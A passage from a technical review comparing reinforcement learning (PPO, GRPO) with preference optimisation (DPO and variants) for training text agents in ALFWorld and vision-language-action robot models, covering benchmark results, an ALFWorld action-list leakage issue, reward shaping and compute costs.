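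Results for commercial models depend heavily on the set-up. Tian and colleagues report that GPT-4o succeeded in 24 per cent of unseen tasks when given images. For text input, *SAPO* lists it at 48.0 per cent, while Tian and colleagues cite an earlier result of 83.6 per cent on unseen tasks. The gap of more than 35 points between the two text results suggests that the prompt or the examples in it matter at least as much as most of the training methods in this section.

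Even a very high score on the text version doesn't show that an agent understands its surroundings. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a simple script that searches places in a fixed order, based on where objects usually were in the training tasks. At each stop it checks only whether the target object is there. It then follows a standard sequence for the type of task. The script solved all 134 unseen tasks in an average of 9.7 steps.

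ALFWorld's list of admissible actions includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is visible there, so the list shows where the target is. A version of the script that read only this list, and not the description of the room, also solved every task. When Chen and Chen added false "take" actions at every location, its success rate fell to 18.7 per cent.

Trained agents also exploit the action list. The 7-billion-parameter GiGPO agent still solved 74.6 per cent of the tasks when the researchers blanked out every observation and left the list intact. It solved 23.9 per cent when the observations were blank and the list contained false actions. The agent also rarely noticed when an action had no effect, repeating the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases.

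The prompts for RL4VLM and TCPO contain the same kind of action list. In the mug example, it includes an action for taking each visible object from the open cabinet. An agent with this list could find the mug without using the image, so its failures may come more from searching and planning than from vision, and higher success wouldn't by itself show better vision. A comparison meant to test visual agents should remove the list or add false actions to it, and report how much each method's success falls.

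Chen and Chen's tests are also relevant to the disputed PPO baselines for text agents. Released models with 1.5 billion parameters completed 50.7 per cent of the 134 unseen tasks when trained with PPO, 60.5 per cent with GRPO and 79.1 per cent with GiGPO. The order matches the usual published tables, but GRPO's lead over PPO is about 10 percentage points instead of 18. Chen and Chen tested no agent trained on preference pairs, so it is unknown whether such agents rely on the action list to the same extent.

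## Comparisons on robot manipulation

On robot arms, PPO has beaten preference training by far wider margins than in ALFWorld. In STARE-VLA, Xu and colleagues raised OpenVLA's success rate on four SimplerEnv tasks from 41.7 to 92.5 per cent with PPO, but only to 43.9 per cent with an offline preference method. PPO probably learned from at least 100 times as much experience, so most of that margin may have little to do with the choice between rewards and preferences.

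### Three methods on one task

Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA to pick up an object and put it on a plate. Each episode used one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, with positions chosen at random. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it on the plate. PPO outperformed both GRPO and DPO, with two random seeds per method. They report the results only as curves, without final figures, and two seeds are too few to show how much PPO's lead varies between runs.

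For DPO, Liu and colleagues used the trajectory-wise loss from *GRAPE* and ranked stored trajectories by the environment's reward. That reward separates trajectories poorly. An arm that misses the object by one centimetre and an arm that never approaches it both score zero, so their trajectories can't form a preference pair. Liu and colleagues' second explanation is the shift from stored data to live execution, which a better score would not remove.

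DPO also had a handicap, because the designers of the trajectory-wise loss ranked trajectories by a richer score:

score = λ₁ × log-probability of the trajectory + λ₂ × stage score + λ₃ × success

The log-probability comes from the model being trained. For the stage score, a VLM divides the task into stages, a vision model marks key points on the objects, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. The stage score is e raised to minus the total cost, so two stages with costs of 0.2 and 0.5 give e^−0.7, or about 0.50.

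Liu and colleagues left out the first two terms so that every method would learn from the same reward. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of what each method does with a sparse reward, but not of the preference method at its best. An ablation in *GRAPE* suggests how much the missing terms matter. The table gives average success in SimplerEnv on familiar tasks and three kinds of unfamiliar ones.

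| How the pairs were chosen | Success |
|---|---|
| Full score | 43.1% |
| Without the model's log-probability | 38.6% |
| Without the stage score | 36.8% |
| Without the success term | 34.4% |
| A random success paired with a random failure | 34.6% |

Ranking by success alone lowered performance by 8.5 points. Part of that drop may come from picking trajectories at random, since the full method pairs the highest-scoring trajectories with the lowest-scoring.

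Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO did poorly because every action changes the environment, which makes its advantage estimates unstable. Another possible cause is that one of their GRPO implementations normalises only the nonzero rewards, which can penalise progress. Suppose four rollouts grasp the object and earn 0.1 each, one of them goes on to place it and earns another 1.0, and the remaining rollouts earn nothing. The five nonzero rewards have a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.36, so a reward of 0.1 becomes −0.5 and a reward of 1.0 becomes +2. An arm that grasps the object and then drops it therefore gets a lower advantage for its approach (−0.5) than an arm that never touches the object (0).

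Another version counts the zeros, which avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues also tried starting every rollout in a group from the same state. All the versions did worse than PPO, so the normalisation can't fully explain the gap.

### What made PPO affordable

Liu and colleagues needed about 42 hours on one A100 GPU for a main PPO run. Their largest memory saving came from attaching a small critic network to the policy's own internal representation, as Zhai and colleagues did, instead of training a second 7-billion-parameter model. A separate critic achieved similar rewards but trained 35 per cent more slowly and needed 81.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 44.4.

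The critic worked best when its input was the representation at the first action token. Using the last action token, or all of them together, gave lower and less stable returns. This is probably because later positions also encode part of the action already selected, while the critic should estimate the value of the state alone.

They also made one pass over each batch of rollouts. More passes increased training time almost proportionally without improving the final result or sample efficiency. Zhai and colleagues had made four passes in ALFWorld, where slow environment steps made reusing data more attractive. The 140 warm-up demonstrations mainly saved environment steps.

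### Success in unfamiliar settings

Liu and colleagues then compared the PPO model with an SFT model trained on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. Training on more demonstrations, up to 64,000, did not improve the SFT model further. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Test condition | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
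| New table surfaces | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New starting poses for the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The published rates are all consistent with 192 test episodes per condition. With that many episodes, the 46-point gap for new starting poses is about ten times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

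PPO did better than SFT in both visual tests shown (new table surfaces and strong image noise), but Liu and colleagues describe the two models as equally robust to visual changes because they compare how much of its original success each model keeps. On new table surfaces, SFT keeps 92 per cent and PPO 90 per cent. With new starting poses, SFT keeps 43 per cent and PPO 85 per cent.

PPO overtook SFT on new objects and tables after about 400,000 environment steps. SFT had trained on a similar amount of experience, since its 16,000 demonstrations average about 20 actions each and contain roughly 315,000 actions in total.

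The SFT model trained on much less varied experience than the PPO model. The planner's demonstrations follow a narrow set of paths and contain no failed grasps, so the SFT model carries on even when the object isn't in the expected position. During PPO, the arm moved through a wider space, missed objects and sometimes recovered. Demonstrations with varied starting poses, or expert corrections collected with DAgger, might have narrowed the gap, but Liu and colleagues tried neither. They also ran these tests only on the SFT and PPO models, so we don't know how a model trained on preferences would have done.

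### How much *GRAPE* improved on SFT

The headline gains in *GRAPE*, 51.79 per cent on familiar tasks and 58.20 per cent on unfamiliar ones, are relative. On the real robot's familiar tasks, for example, success rose by 22.5 percentage points, from 45 to 67.5 per cent, rates that match 18 and 27 successes in 40 attempts. The relative gain was 46.1 per cent in SimplerEnv, which implies that the SFT model succeeded roughly 30 per cent of the time. It was only 7.4 per cent in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which SFT already does well.

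Preference pairs can also train a model for aims other than finishing the task. With a score that was stricter about collisions, the same method cut the real robot's collision rate from 53.3 per cent after SFT to 29.8 per cent. That version succeeded 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for a version trained only for task completion. A third version, trained for speed, averaged 126 steps compared with the SFT model's 142, but collided slightly more often. A PPO reward could include the same cost functions, so this flexibility comes more from them than from the preference loss.

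The experiments include no PPO baseline. *GRAPE* argues that PPO is impractical for VLAs because of the effort needed to collect online trajectories and define a reward. The 42-hour run by Liu and colleagues largely answers that objection for a fast simulator, but it still applies to a physical robot.

### Stages for preferences and for rewards

Xu and colleagues used the same division of tasks into stages to improve both a preference method and PPO. Fixed rules detect each stage from the positions of the gripper and the object. In a pick-and-place task, the reaching stage ends when the gripper arrives at the object, the grasping stage ends when the object rises above a small height, and the moving stage ends when the object comes close to its destination. The task succeeds if the object stays in place after the arm releases it.

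For preference training, each stage has its own margin. Every segment gets the score

segment score = average log-ratio of its actions − λ × stage cost

where the cost is typically the average distance to that stage's target. In the published algorithm, the trajectory that succeeded overall supplies the preferred segment at every stage that the method compares. A good reach in a failed attempt can therefore still become less probable.

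The cost term also seems to work against Xu and colleagues' aim of concentrating training on the stages where the two attempts differ most. The cost of a stored segment is a fixed number, so it only shifts the margin. If the log-ratios are still zero and the preferred segment's lower cost adds 1 to the margin, the gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The pair then has less influence because the preferred segment was clearly better. The code may differ from the formula, or the term may be too small to matter. Either way, the benefit more likely comes from splitting the trajectory than from the costs.

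For PPO, Xu and colleagues turn the distance to the current target into a potential:

Φ = σ(1 − distance / scale)

This equals 0.50 when the distance matches the scale and 0.73 at the target. The reward includes the change in potential, the form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. But the potential resets at each stage. When the arm lifts a firmly held cube, Φ drops from 0.73 at the end of grasping to about 0.50 at the start of moving. With γ = 0.99, the shaping term for that step is 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.73, or about −0.24, so the arm receives a small penalty for making progress. Adding 1 to the potential for every completed stage would remove the drop. PPO evidently trained successfully despite the drop, perhaps because the critic learned that lifting the cube leads to larger rewards.

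The full method runs three kinds of training in sequence: SFT on demonstrations, stage-wise preference training, and PPO with the shaped reward.

### Results on two benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0.5, a newer VLA from Physical Intelligence. The SimplerEnv tasks are the four WidowX tasks described earlier. The ManiSkill3 tasks are stacking one cube on another, pushing a cube, pulling a cube, and lifting a peg from the table and standing it upright. The PPO baseline for OpenVLA follows the recipe of Liu and colleagues, and the one for π0.5 comes from the π_RL method.

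| Training | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | π0.5, SimplerEnv | π0.5, ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.7% | 15.0% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| Trajectory-wise preferences | 43.9% | 18.0% | 53.6% | 22.6% |
| Stage-wise preferences | 51.6% | 20.8% | 60.5% | 27.7% |
| PPO, or π_RL for π0.5 | 92.5% | 70.5% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| PPO with stage-wise shaping | 94.6% | 93.4% | 84.5% | 86.7% |
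| SFT, stage-wise preferences, then shaped PPO | 98.0% | 96.4% | 91.5% | 89.9% |

Each average covers 300 test episodes for each of four tasks, so a difference between two rates near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points. The 2.2-point gain from trajectory-wise preferences on SimplerEnv could therefore be chance. Training π0.5 with the same loss lowered its success rate on the two benchmarks by 3.5 and 3.0 points. Chance could explain either drop, but neither result suggests a benefit. Stage-wise preferences beat SFT by 2 to 10 points in all four columns.

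For the same model, every PPO result is at least 19 points above every preference optimisation result. Xu and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its score on the benchmarks themselves, and they evaluated PPO at least twice as often during training. Having more checkpoints to choose from favours PPO slightly, but it can't account for a gap this large.

Putting preference training before shaped PPO added 3.0 to 7.0 points across all four columns, but the three-stage models also had 50,000 extra optimisation steps and additional data. A control with the same amount of extra training, using more SFT or a longer PPO run, would show whether the preferences helped. Some of OpenVLA's task results in the last row, such as 98.5 and 97.5 per cent, are impossible with exactly 300 episodes, so the test for that row may have been different.

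### Where shaping helped

Shaping added 2 points to OpenVLA's PPO result on SimplerEnv but 23 points on ManiSkill3. Two tasks account for nearly all of the ManiSkill3 gain.

| ManiSkill3 task | SFT | PPO | PPO with shaping | Gain from shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | 12.0% | 64.0% | 92.7% | 28.7 points |
| Push a cube | 11.7% | 95.7% | 96.0% | 0.3 points |
| Pull a cube | 31.0% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 5.0 points |
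| Stand a peg upright | 5.3% | 32.0% | 89.7% | 57.7 points |

A task with a low starting success rate doesn't necessarily need shaping. Stacking and pushing both started at about 12 per cent, but PPO solved pushing almost completely without shaping. Many slightly different movements succeed in pushing. In stacking, the arm must align the cube before releasing it, and the peg has to reach one orientation, but a sparse reward gives no credit for being almost aligned.

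Xu and colleagues tested this by removing the shaping from one stage at a time. Success fell by more than 20 points on both stacking and peg lifting when they removed it from the final stage, and fell less when they removed it from the reaching or grasping stage. If detectors are hard to build, it is therefore best to start with the one for the last precise movement.

The type of task doesn't reliably predict how much shaping helps either. SimplerEnv also has a stacking task, but shaping raised success there by only 1.7 points because PPO had already reached 92.0 per cent without it. With π0.5, shaping added 17.3 points on the peg task and 8.4 on ManiSkill3's stacking task. These gains were smaller than with OpenVLA, partly because π0.5 had already done better under PPO without shaping. A short run with the sparse reward would show whether success levels off early enough to justify the work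 of shaping.

### The amount and freshness of the data

The preference methods in these experiments were offline. For ManiSkill3, Xu and colleagues describe 50 preference pairs per task, or 100 trajectories. Each trajectory lasts at most 30 steps, so the pairs contain at most 3,000 environment steps. PPO ran for 600,000, at least 200 times as many. If the SimplerEnv set had the same number of pairs, with episodes of up to 60 steps, it would contain at most 6,000 steps, the size of one PPO batch. PPO collected 100 such batches, each with the latest version of the model.

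The SimplerEnv preference pairs came from Octo, a smaller robot policy, rather than from OpenVLA itself, so many of OpenVLA's typical mistakes may never have appeared among the rejected examples. The two versions of Octo that Xu and colleagues list average 16 and 30 per cent success on these tasks, below the 41.7 per cent of the OpenVLA model that was meant to learn from the pairs.

Xu and colleagues also used simpler labels than the original method, ranking trajectories by cumulative reward. Their "GRAPE" baseline therefore applies the trajectory-wise loss once, to another model's data. *GRAPE* itself samples trajectories from the current model, ranks them with the full score and repeats the process. Its SimplerEnv gain over SFT was about 14 points, compared with 2.2 for the baseline. The difference fits the idea that fresh data and better ranking matter a great deal, although the two papers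 also start from different SFT models.

A fairer test would give both methods the same rollouts. One copy of the model would train on the rewards from each batch with PPO, and another would train on pairs of successes and failures from the same batch. Tian and colleagues ran a similar comparison in ALFWorld with data from a tree search, and their reward-based method outperformed DPO by 7 points. Robot manipulation may be different, but that result suggests a 49-point gap between PPO and preference optimisation could shrink considerably with matched data.

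Collecting preferences online on a physical robot is feasible. In the SPEAR project, Wu and colleagues taught a Mobile ALOHA robot three manipulation tasks entirely online from a VLM's preferences. But they used those preferences to train a reward model for a small control network, so the result doesn't show how well DPO would work with a VLA that keeps collecting its own preference pairs.

PPO loses much of its advantage when it has little experience to learn from. In *TGRPO*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks that involve putting a grocery item in a basket. Each task had only 30 training episodes of up to 200 steps, run in several copies of the environment at once. Average success was 86.4 per cent after SFT and 86.6 per cent after PPO. They also set the learning rate for PPO at least ten times lower than for their own method, because higher values made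 training unstable.

That method, TGRPO, is a form of GRPO with a staged reward written by a language model. It adds two advantages, one comparing whole rollouts and the other comparing the rewards of different rollouts at the same time step. It reached 91.0 per cent success, but Chen and colleagues tuned the two weights separately for each task and reported the best of several runs. With 50 test episodes per task, taking the best of three runs would raise the average by roughly 4 points even if training had changed nothing. Success was 86.8 per cent with only the whole-rollout comparison, almost the same as PPO, and 73.6 per cent with only the time-step comparison, well below SFT.

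### DPO without token probabilities

One possible reason π0.5 responds poorly to trajectory-wise preferences is that DPO needs the probability of each action. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, so it provides these probabilities directly. π0.5 instead uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a sequence of continuous movements in ten small steps. Calculating the exact probability of that sequence would take a great deal of computation.

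Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, replaces the log-probability with a measure of prediction error. Let x₁ be a recorded movement and x₀ random noise. The program mixes them in different proportions and asks the model for the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. The substitute is

−average of |predicted direction − (x₁ − x₀)|²

A movement counts as more probable when the model predicts its direction more accurately. Training used about 200 preference pairs for each of LIBERO's four task suites.

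*CrossVLA* reports an average gain of 1.15 points for π0.5, from 96.85 to 98.0 per cent. The lower figure comes from results published by π0.5's developers. When Liu tested the SFT and DPO models in the same set-up, both scored 100, 98, 100 and 94 per cent in the four suites. The substitute made training stable, but there is no evidence that it improved the robot's behaviour. SFT already scored so close to 100 per cent that a test of 50 episodes per suite could hardly have detected an improvement.

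OpenVLA had more room to improve, and its average rose from 62.8 to 73.2 per cent after DPO, still below its published SFT average of 76.5 per cent. Liu attributes the low starting point to default sampling settings, which let the model pick less probable actions more often. The preference pairs came from rollouts with random noise added to the actions, so DPO may mainly have taught the model to act less randomly. Testing the SFT model at a lower sampling temperature would show how much of DPO's gain remains.

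### Preferences that make the model use the image

Preference pairs can compare something other than good and bad attempts at a task. In *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) used them to correct the tendency of a VLA's movements to depend only weakly on the camera image. They measured this dependence by heavily distorting the image and calculating the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities before and after. A value near zero means the image had almost no effect on those probabilities.

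OpenVLA depended more on the image in successful rollouts than in failed ones. This doesn't prove that ignoring the image caused the failures, since a robot that has already gone wrong may see unfamiliar images that it can't interpret.

VISTA builds its preference pairs from existing demonstrations. A tracking program follows points in the video over the next eight actions and draws their paths on the current image. The demonstrator's actions, which match these paths, are the preferred response. The rejected response is a sequence of actions from another example in the same batch, which is a plausible robot movement but doesn't match the image. The model can tell the two apart only by looking at the image. Nobody has to run the robot or judge an attempt to make the pairs.

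The drawn paths show future motion, so they aren't available when the robot acts. A final round of SFT therefore trains the model on images without the paths, while keeping its internal representation close to that of the DPO-trained model on images with them. In an ablation on one LIBERO suite, removing this constraint lowered success and the model's dependence on the image.

Across LIBERO, success rose from 76.3 to 79.4 per cent, a gain of about 2.4 standard errors with 2,000 episodes behind each figure. On CALVIN, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row, the average number completed hardly changed for OpenVLA (3.31 to 3.34) but rose from 3.87 to 4.02 for OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous movements. Chen and colleagues could use DPO for that version without a substitute probability because they applied the preference loss to the token-based model and transferred only that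 model's internal representation.

These gains are much smaller than PPO's in simulation, but VISTA trains without environment steps or a reward. Its data doesn't include the robot's own mistakes, however, so it can't teach the arm to recover from a missed grasp the way PPO did for Liu and colleagues.

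## Counting the cost, choosing a method and combining the two

VISTA's three-point gain on LIBERO took no environment steps, while PPO's gains of 40 points or more in simulation took hundreds of thousands. To judge which method is more efficient, we need to compare everything each one consumed as well as their success rates, but papers on preference optimisation and PPO tend to count different resources.

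### What a comparison should count

The table lists six costs to report for every method, including the SFT stage before it.

| Cost | What to include | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Every expert episode, including those behind the SFT or reference model | 140 before PPO and 16,000 for the SFT baseline, in the experiments of Liu and colleagues |
| Environment steps | Training rollouts, episodes run to form pairs, failed search branches and discarded rollouts | 15,000 for RL4VLM on the card tasks |
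| Labelled pairs | The pairs, the separate episodes behind them and the source of the labels | 15,000 preference samples for D2PO, from an unreported number of search steps |
| Processor time | Hours multiplied by the number of processors, with their type, for every stage | About 42 hours on one A100 for PPO, in the experiments of Liu and colleagues |
| Memory | The peak on one processor | Under 40 gigabytes for RL4VLM |
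| Reward engineering | Detectors, subgoals, queries to a judge and people's time | 720 VLM comparisons and about 364 drawer resets by hand in SPEAR's real-robot test |

Demonstrations can need filtering even when a program produces them. About a third of the motion planner's actions hardly moved the arm, and SFT models that learned from them often got stuck, so Liu and colleagues removed those actions before training.

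Memory figures depend on how many parameters are trained. RL4VLM and the PPO runs by Liu and colleagues both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. With a fixed dataset, DPO can also save memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them, so that only one model has to be in memory during training.

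### Processor time

RL4VLM took 30 hours to run 15,000 environment steps, or 7.2 seconds a step. *ROAD-VLA* (2026) reports 25.4 hours on one H100 for 850,000 steps of PPO on a robot task with noisy images, or 0.11 seconds a step, which is 67 times as fast. Its model generates seven tokens per action instead of a paragraph of thoughts, and its simulator runs 64 scenes at once. The number of environment steps is therefore a poor guide to training time without the time per step.

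Training time varies even within one simulator. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports about 30 hours on two H200s for 300 GRPO updates in ALFWorld, with episodes of at most 15 steps. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports about 45 hours on four A800s for an ALFWorld run. These come to about 60 and 180 GPU-hours, though the two types of GPU differ in speed.

Better software is also making online training faster. *AcceRL* (2026) describes a system in which the simulators don't have to wait for the model to finish generating actions. In a comparison on four H200s, it completed 2,000 training steps in 6.5 hours, 2.4 times as fast as RLinf, another system for training VLAs. Arguments against PPO based on running times from 2024 or 2025 may therefore be out of date.

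Comparable figures for preference methods are scarcer. Xu and colleagues used 50,000 optimisation steps per model for preference training, which can't be converted into hours without knowing the hardware and batch size. *Agentic-DPO* used four A6000s and provides one of the few direct comparisons with online training, in relative compute per training step. It also needed fewer demonstrations in tool use, where a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a quarter of the expert trajectories matched SFT on all of them, with the same variations in format.

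Several other papers compare an online stage with an alternative that uses less compute. *PF-RL* (2026) measures SFT and GRPO for a VLA on the same eight A800s. *GROW* (2026) trains a VLM agent for Minecraft on eight H200s, with SFT on 3 million examples and then reinforcement learning. *When to Switch* (2026) compares RACE, a supervised method that lets a robot carry out more actions between model calls, with PolicyTrim, which uses online reinforcement learning for a similar purpose. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares offline reinforcement learning with online GRPO.

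| Source | Cheaper stage | Online stage | Ratio of processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GROW* | SFT: about 3 days | About 5 days | 1.7 |
| *PF-RL* | SFT: 8.3 hours | GRPO: 27.6 hours | 3.3 |
| *Agentic-DPO* | Preference training: 1.6 times SFT per step | GRPO: 13.6 times SFT per step | 8.5 per step |
| Gao and colleagues | Offline training: 68 hours on four RTX 4090s for four LIBERO suites | GRPO: about 175 hours on eight A100s for one suite | 21 per suite |
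| *When to Switch* | RACE: under about 18 hours for four suites | PolicyTrim: an estimated 1,828 hours for four suites | Over 100 |

The ratios range from less than 2 to more than 100, so no single ratio is typical of online training. The ratio for Minecraft is low because its SFT stage was resource-intensive. The highest ratio is partly due to PolicyTrim training a separate model for each suite, whereas RACE trains one model for all four.

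### Offline training without preference pairs

OGPO, Gao and colleagues' method, is useful here because it needs little compute and works offline but still learns from rewards. A program cuts each stored robot trajectory wherever the gripper opens or closes, which usually marks the end of a stage such as grasping. Every stage of a successful trajectory counts as completed. For failed trajectories, a VLM with 72 billion parameters labels whether the robot achieved each stage's goal, based on the stage's first, middle and last frames.

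Completed stages earn rewards for progress and failed stages end with a penalty. A critic learns to predict these rewards, and training then imitates the stored actions with weights of

weight = exp(advantage / β), up to a maximum of 20

With β = 1, an action with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37, so the model learns about seven times as much from the first. An ordinary imitation term on the successful demonstrations keeps the movements feasible. Because the method only reweights imitation, it works with π0.5's continuous movements and doesn't need the action probabilities that make DPO difficult to use with them.

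On LIBERO, OGPO raised π0.5 from 77.1 to 97.1 per cent, and PPO raised the same starting model to 98.0. SFT on the full set of demonstrations reached 96.85, so LIBERO scores barely distinguish these methods. The differences were larger on MetaWorld, where an earlier model, π0, reached 50.8 per cent with SFT, 81.0 with OGPO and 85.8 with PPO.

OGPO came within five points of PPO without using any preference pairs, which suggests that much of the saving credited to preference methods comes from training offline. Two details weaken the comparison of the resources each method needs. The online training time is for GRPO, while the success rates are for PPO. OGPO also learns from failed trajectories, which somebody has to collect by running a robot or a simulator.

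### When an offline stage pays for itself

Suppose an offline stage takes C_off hours and shortens an online stage of C_on hours by a fraction f, with the same final success rate. The offline stage saves time if

f × C_on > C_off

In *PF-RL*, SFT takes 8.3 hours and GRPO takes 27.6, so SFT must shorten GRPO by at least 30 per cent to avoid lengthening training overall. A preference stage that took 1.6 times as long as SFT, as in *Agentic-DPO*, would take 13.3 hours and have to shorten GRPO by 48 per cent. If forming the pairs also required five hours of new rollouts, the threshold would rise to 66 per cent.

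An offline stage that halved online training time would therefore save 5.5 hours in the first case and half an hour in the second, but add 4.5 hours in the third. If the offline stage alone reached the required success rate, training would not need an online stage. Measuring f takes two online runs, one after the offline stage and one without it, both stopped at the same success rate.

This calculation covers only processor time. An hour of online training on a physical robot also takes an hour of someone's attention, so an offline stage can be worthwhile there even if it uses more processor time than it saves.

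### Four questions for choosing a method

The choice of method depends partly on whether the simulator can run scenes in parallel and be reset to an exact state. Parallel scenes favour PPO because they make fresh experience quick to collect. The best evidence is PPO's lead over DPO and GRPO in the fast simulator that Liu and colleagues used. Exact resets help preference methods at least as much as PPO, since both sides of a pair can then start from the same scene. PPO may be impractical with a slow simulator. At 7.2 seconds a step, the 600,000 steps that Xu and colleagues used for PPO in ManiSkill3 would take 50 days. A slow simulator therefore favours step-level pairs built from stored demonstrations, although the evidence that they can match online training comes from software agents.

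The next step is to measure how often the SFT model already succeeds, which takes only a few hundred test episodes. Online methods learn most from a mixture of successes and failures. A small group of rollouts rarely contains both at a success rate of 2 per cent, but often does at 20 per cent. Preference methods that pair successes with failures also need both.

If the success rate is near zero, better demonstrations are usually the first remedy. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that adapt to a new task with about 50 demonstrations. Preference pairs that contrast an expert's action with the model's likely mistake can also help, because they don't require the model to succeed, though it must at least write valid commands. If the success rate is already around 97 per cent, as it is for the best SFT models on LIBERO, neither preference optimisation nor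 PPO can improve it much.

Online reinforcement learning with a shaped reward suits tasks where a program can measure progress. *Agentic-VLA* (2026) compares rewards on LIBERO's long tasks, starting from an SFT model with 85.8 per cent success. Rewarding only success raised this to 87.7 per cent in 2,100 iterations, while rewarding progress raised it to 91.3 per cent in 1,850. The paper's totals for its full method imply 32 rollouts per iteration, and at that rate these two runs used about 67,000 and 59,000 rollouts. The full method, which also adapts the reward, guides exploration with language and reuses past experience, reached 98.1 per cent in 700 iterations.

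Preferences are the natural choice when nobody can write a progress measure but a person or a VLM can recognise the better of two attempts. The evidence for this case is weaker, because the real-robot test of human corrections was small and VLM judges often mislabel pairs that look alike.

Finally, failures on real hardware can cause damage. The survey advises using reinforcement learning from deployment only where many autonomous trials can run safely. *Agentic-VLA* needed 22,400 rollouts, the lower of the two totals it compares. At one minute per rollout, including the reset, a single robot would need about 16 days of continuous running. Where failures could do serious damage, it is therefore better to train offline or have a person take over before the damage happens. The survey also recommends keeping every episode, including failed ones, because newer methods can learn from them. PPO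 can run in simulation first if a good simulator exists.

### Preference pairs for goals, PPO for actions

The two methods can also train different parts of one system. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) use preference pairs to train a VLM that sets goals, and PPO to train a small network that pursues them. The agent plays Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional survival game with 17 actions and 22 achievements, such as making stone tools and collecting a diamond.

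The VLM is an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. It receives the picture, a text description and an instruction, and writes a list of goals with a priority for each. A text encoder turns this list into numbers, which the small network receives along with the picture. The rewards come from the game, mainly 1 for each new achievement, so the network can learn to ignore goals that don't help.

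To build their dataset, CCGP-2M, Qi and colleagues ran agents whose goals came from planning code written by two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents took 60 million environment steps in ordinary games and another 30 million in games in which the agent began with an iron pickaxe. The second set was needed because only 0.1 per cent of the observations kept from ordinary games included a diamond, compared with 53 per cent of those kept from the games with a pickaxe.

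The final dataset has 2 million pairs, chosen after removing repeated and malformed records and giving priority to informative moments and rare goals. The better reply in each pair is the goal list that the planning code produced. The worse reply is a list that fits the moment less well. It may come from an earlier or later point in the same game, mix goals from neighbouring steps, or contain the same goals with different priorities. For example, it might tell an agent that still has no wood to mine iron. The original list is only assumed to be better, because no agent played on from the same point with the altered one.

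The VLM first learned to imitate the better lists, and DPO then trained it on the pairs. The model soon ranked almost all of the pairs correctly, and its margins kept growing. But the agent scored 31.9 when guided by the DPO model, compared with 32.1 when guided by the SFT model.

Qi and colleagues suggest that many of the worse lists were easy negatives, replies that a model can reject without learning much about good planning. This fits the earlier warning about large margins and flat success rates. However, when describing how the same lists were made, the paper calls them "hard negatives" because they are fluent and correctly formatted. KLDPO, an existing variant of DPO, also ranked the pairs almost perfectly, and its agent scored 33.7, so near-perfect ranking doesn't rule out a gain or predict one.

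Their own loss, KLTDPO, makes two changes. The first subtracts a correction K from the usual DPO margin m:

K = β × (drift along the worse reply − drift along the better reply)

loss = −log σ(m − K)

The drift is the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model at each token position, summed over the reply. Suppose m is 0.3, β is 0.1, and the drift is 2 along the worse reply and 1 along the better one. K is then 0.1, so the margin falls to 0.2 and the loss rises from 0.55 to 0.60. A model therefore no longer gets the full margin when its predictions change drastically along the worse reply.

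The second change, taken from KLDPO, gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. Training minimises the loss for the worst-case mixture of pairs within a set distance of the real data. This makes each pair's weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates training on fewer pairs. With τ = 0.5, a pair with a loss of 0.69 counts 3.6 times as much as one with a loss of 0.05. Wrongly labelled pairs also gain influence, because they too have high losses. A pair can be wrongly labelled because a list with slightly different priorities might have been just as good as the original.

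The main measure is a score that rewards breadth. If sᵢ is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocks achievement i,

score = exp(average of log(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

An agent that always unlocks one of two achievements and never the other scores 9, while one that unlocks each in half its games scores 50. The table gives results after 5 million steps of PPO, with standard deviations.

| Source of goals | Score | Reward |
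|---|---|---|
| None (PPO alone) | 24.8 ± 5.7 | 11.9 ± 1.1 |
| Untuned VLM | 26.7 ± 3.3 | 11.8 ± 0.5 |
| VLM with SFT | 32.1 ± 0.7 | 13.0 ± 0.2 |
| VLM with DPO | 31.9 ± 1.1 | 13.1 ± 0.3 |
| VLM with TDPO (token-level drift only) | 32.6 ± 1.0 | 13.4 ± 0.2 |
| VLM with KLDPO (reweighting only) | 33.7 ± 1.0 | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| VLM with KLTDPO (both) | 34.9 ± 0.7 | 14.0 ± 0.2 |
| Planning code by DeepSeek-R1 | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 13.0 ± 0.3 |

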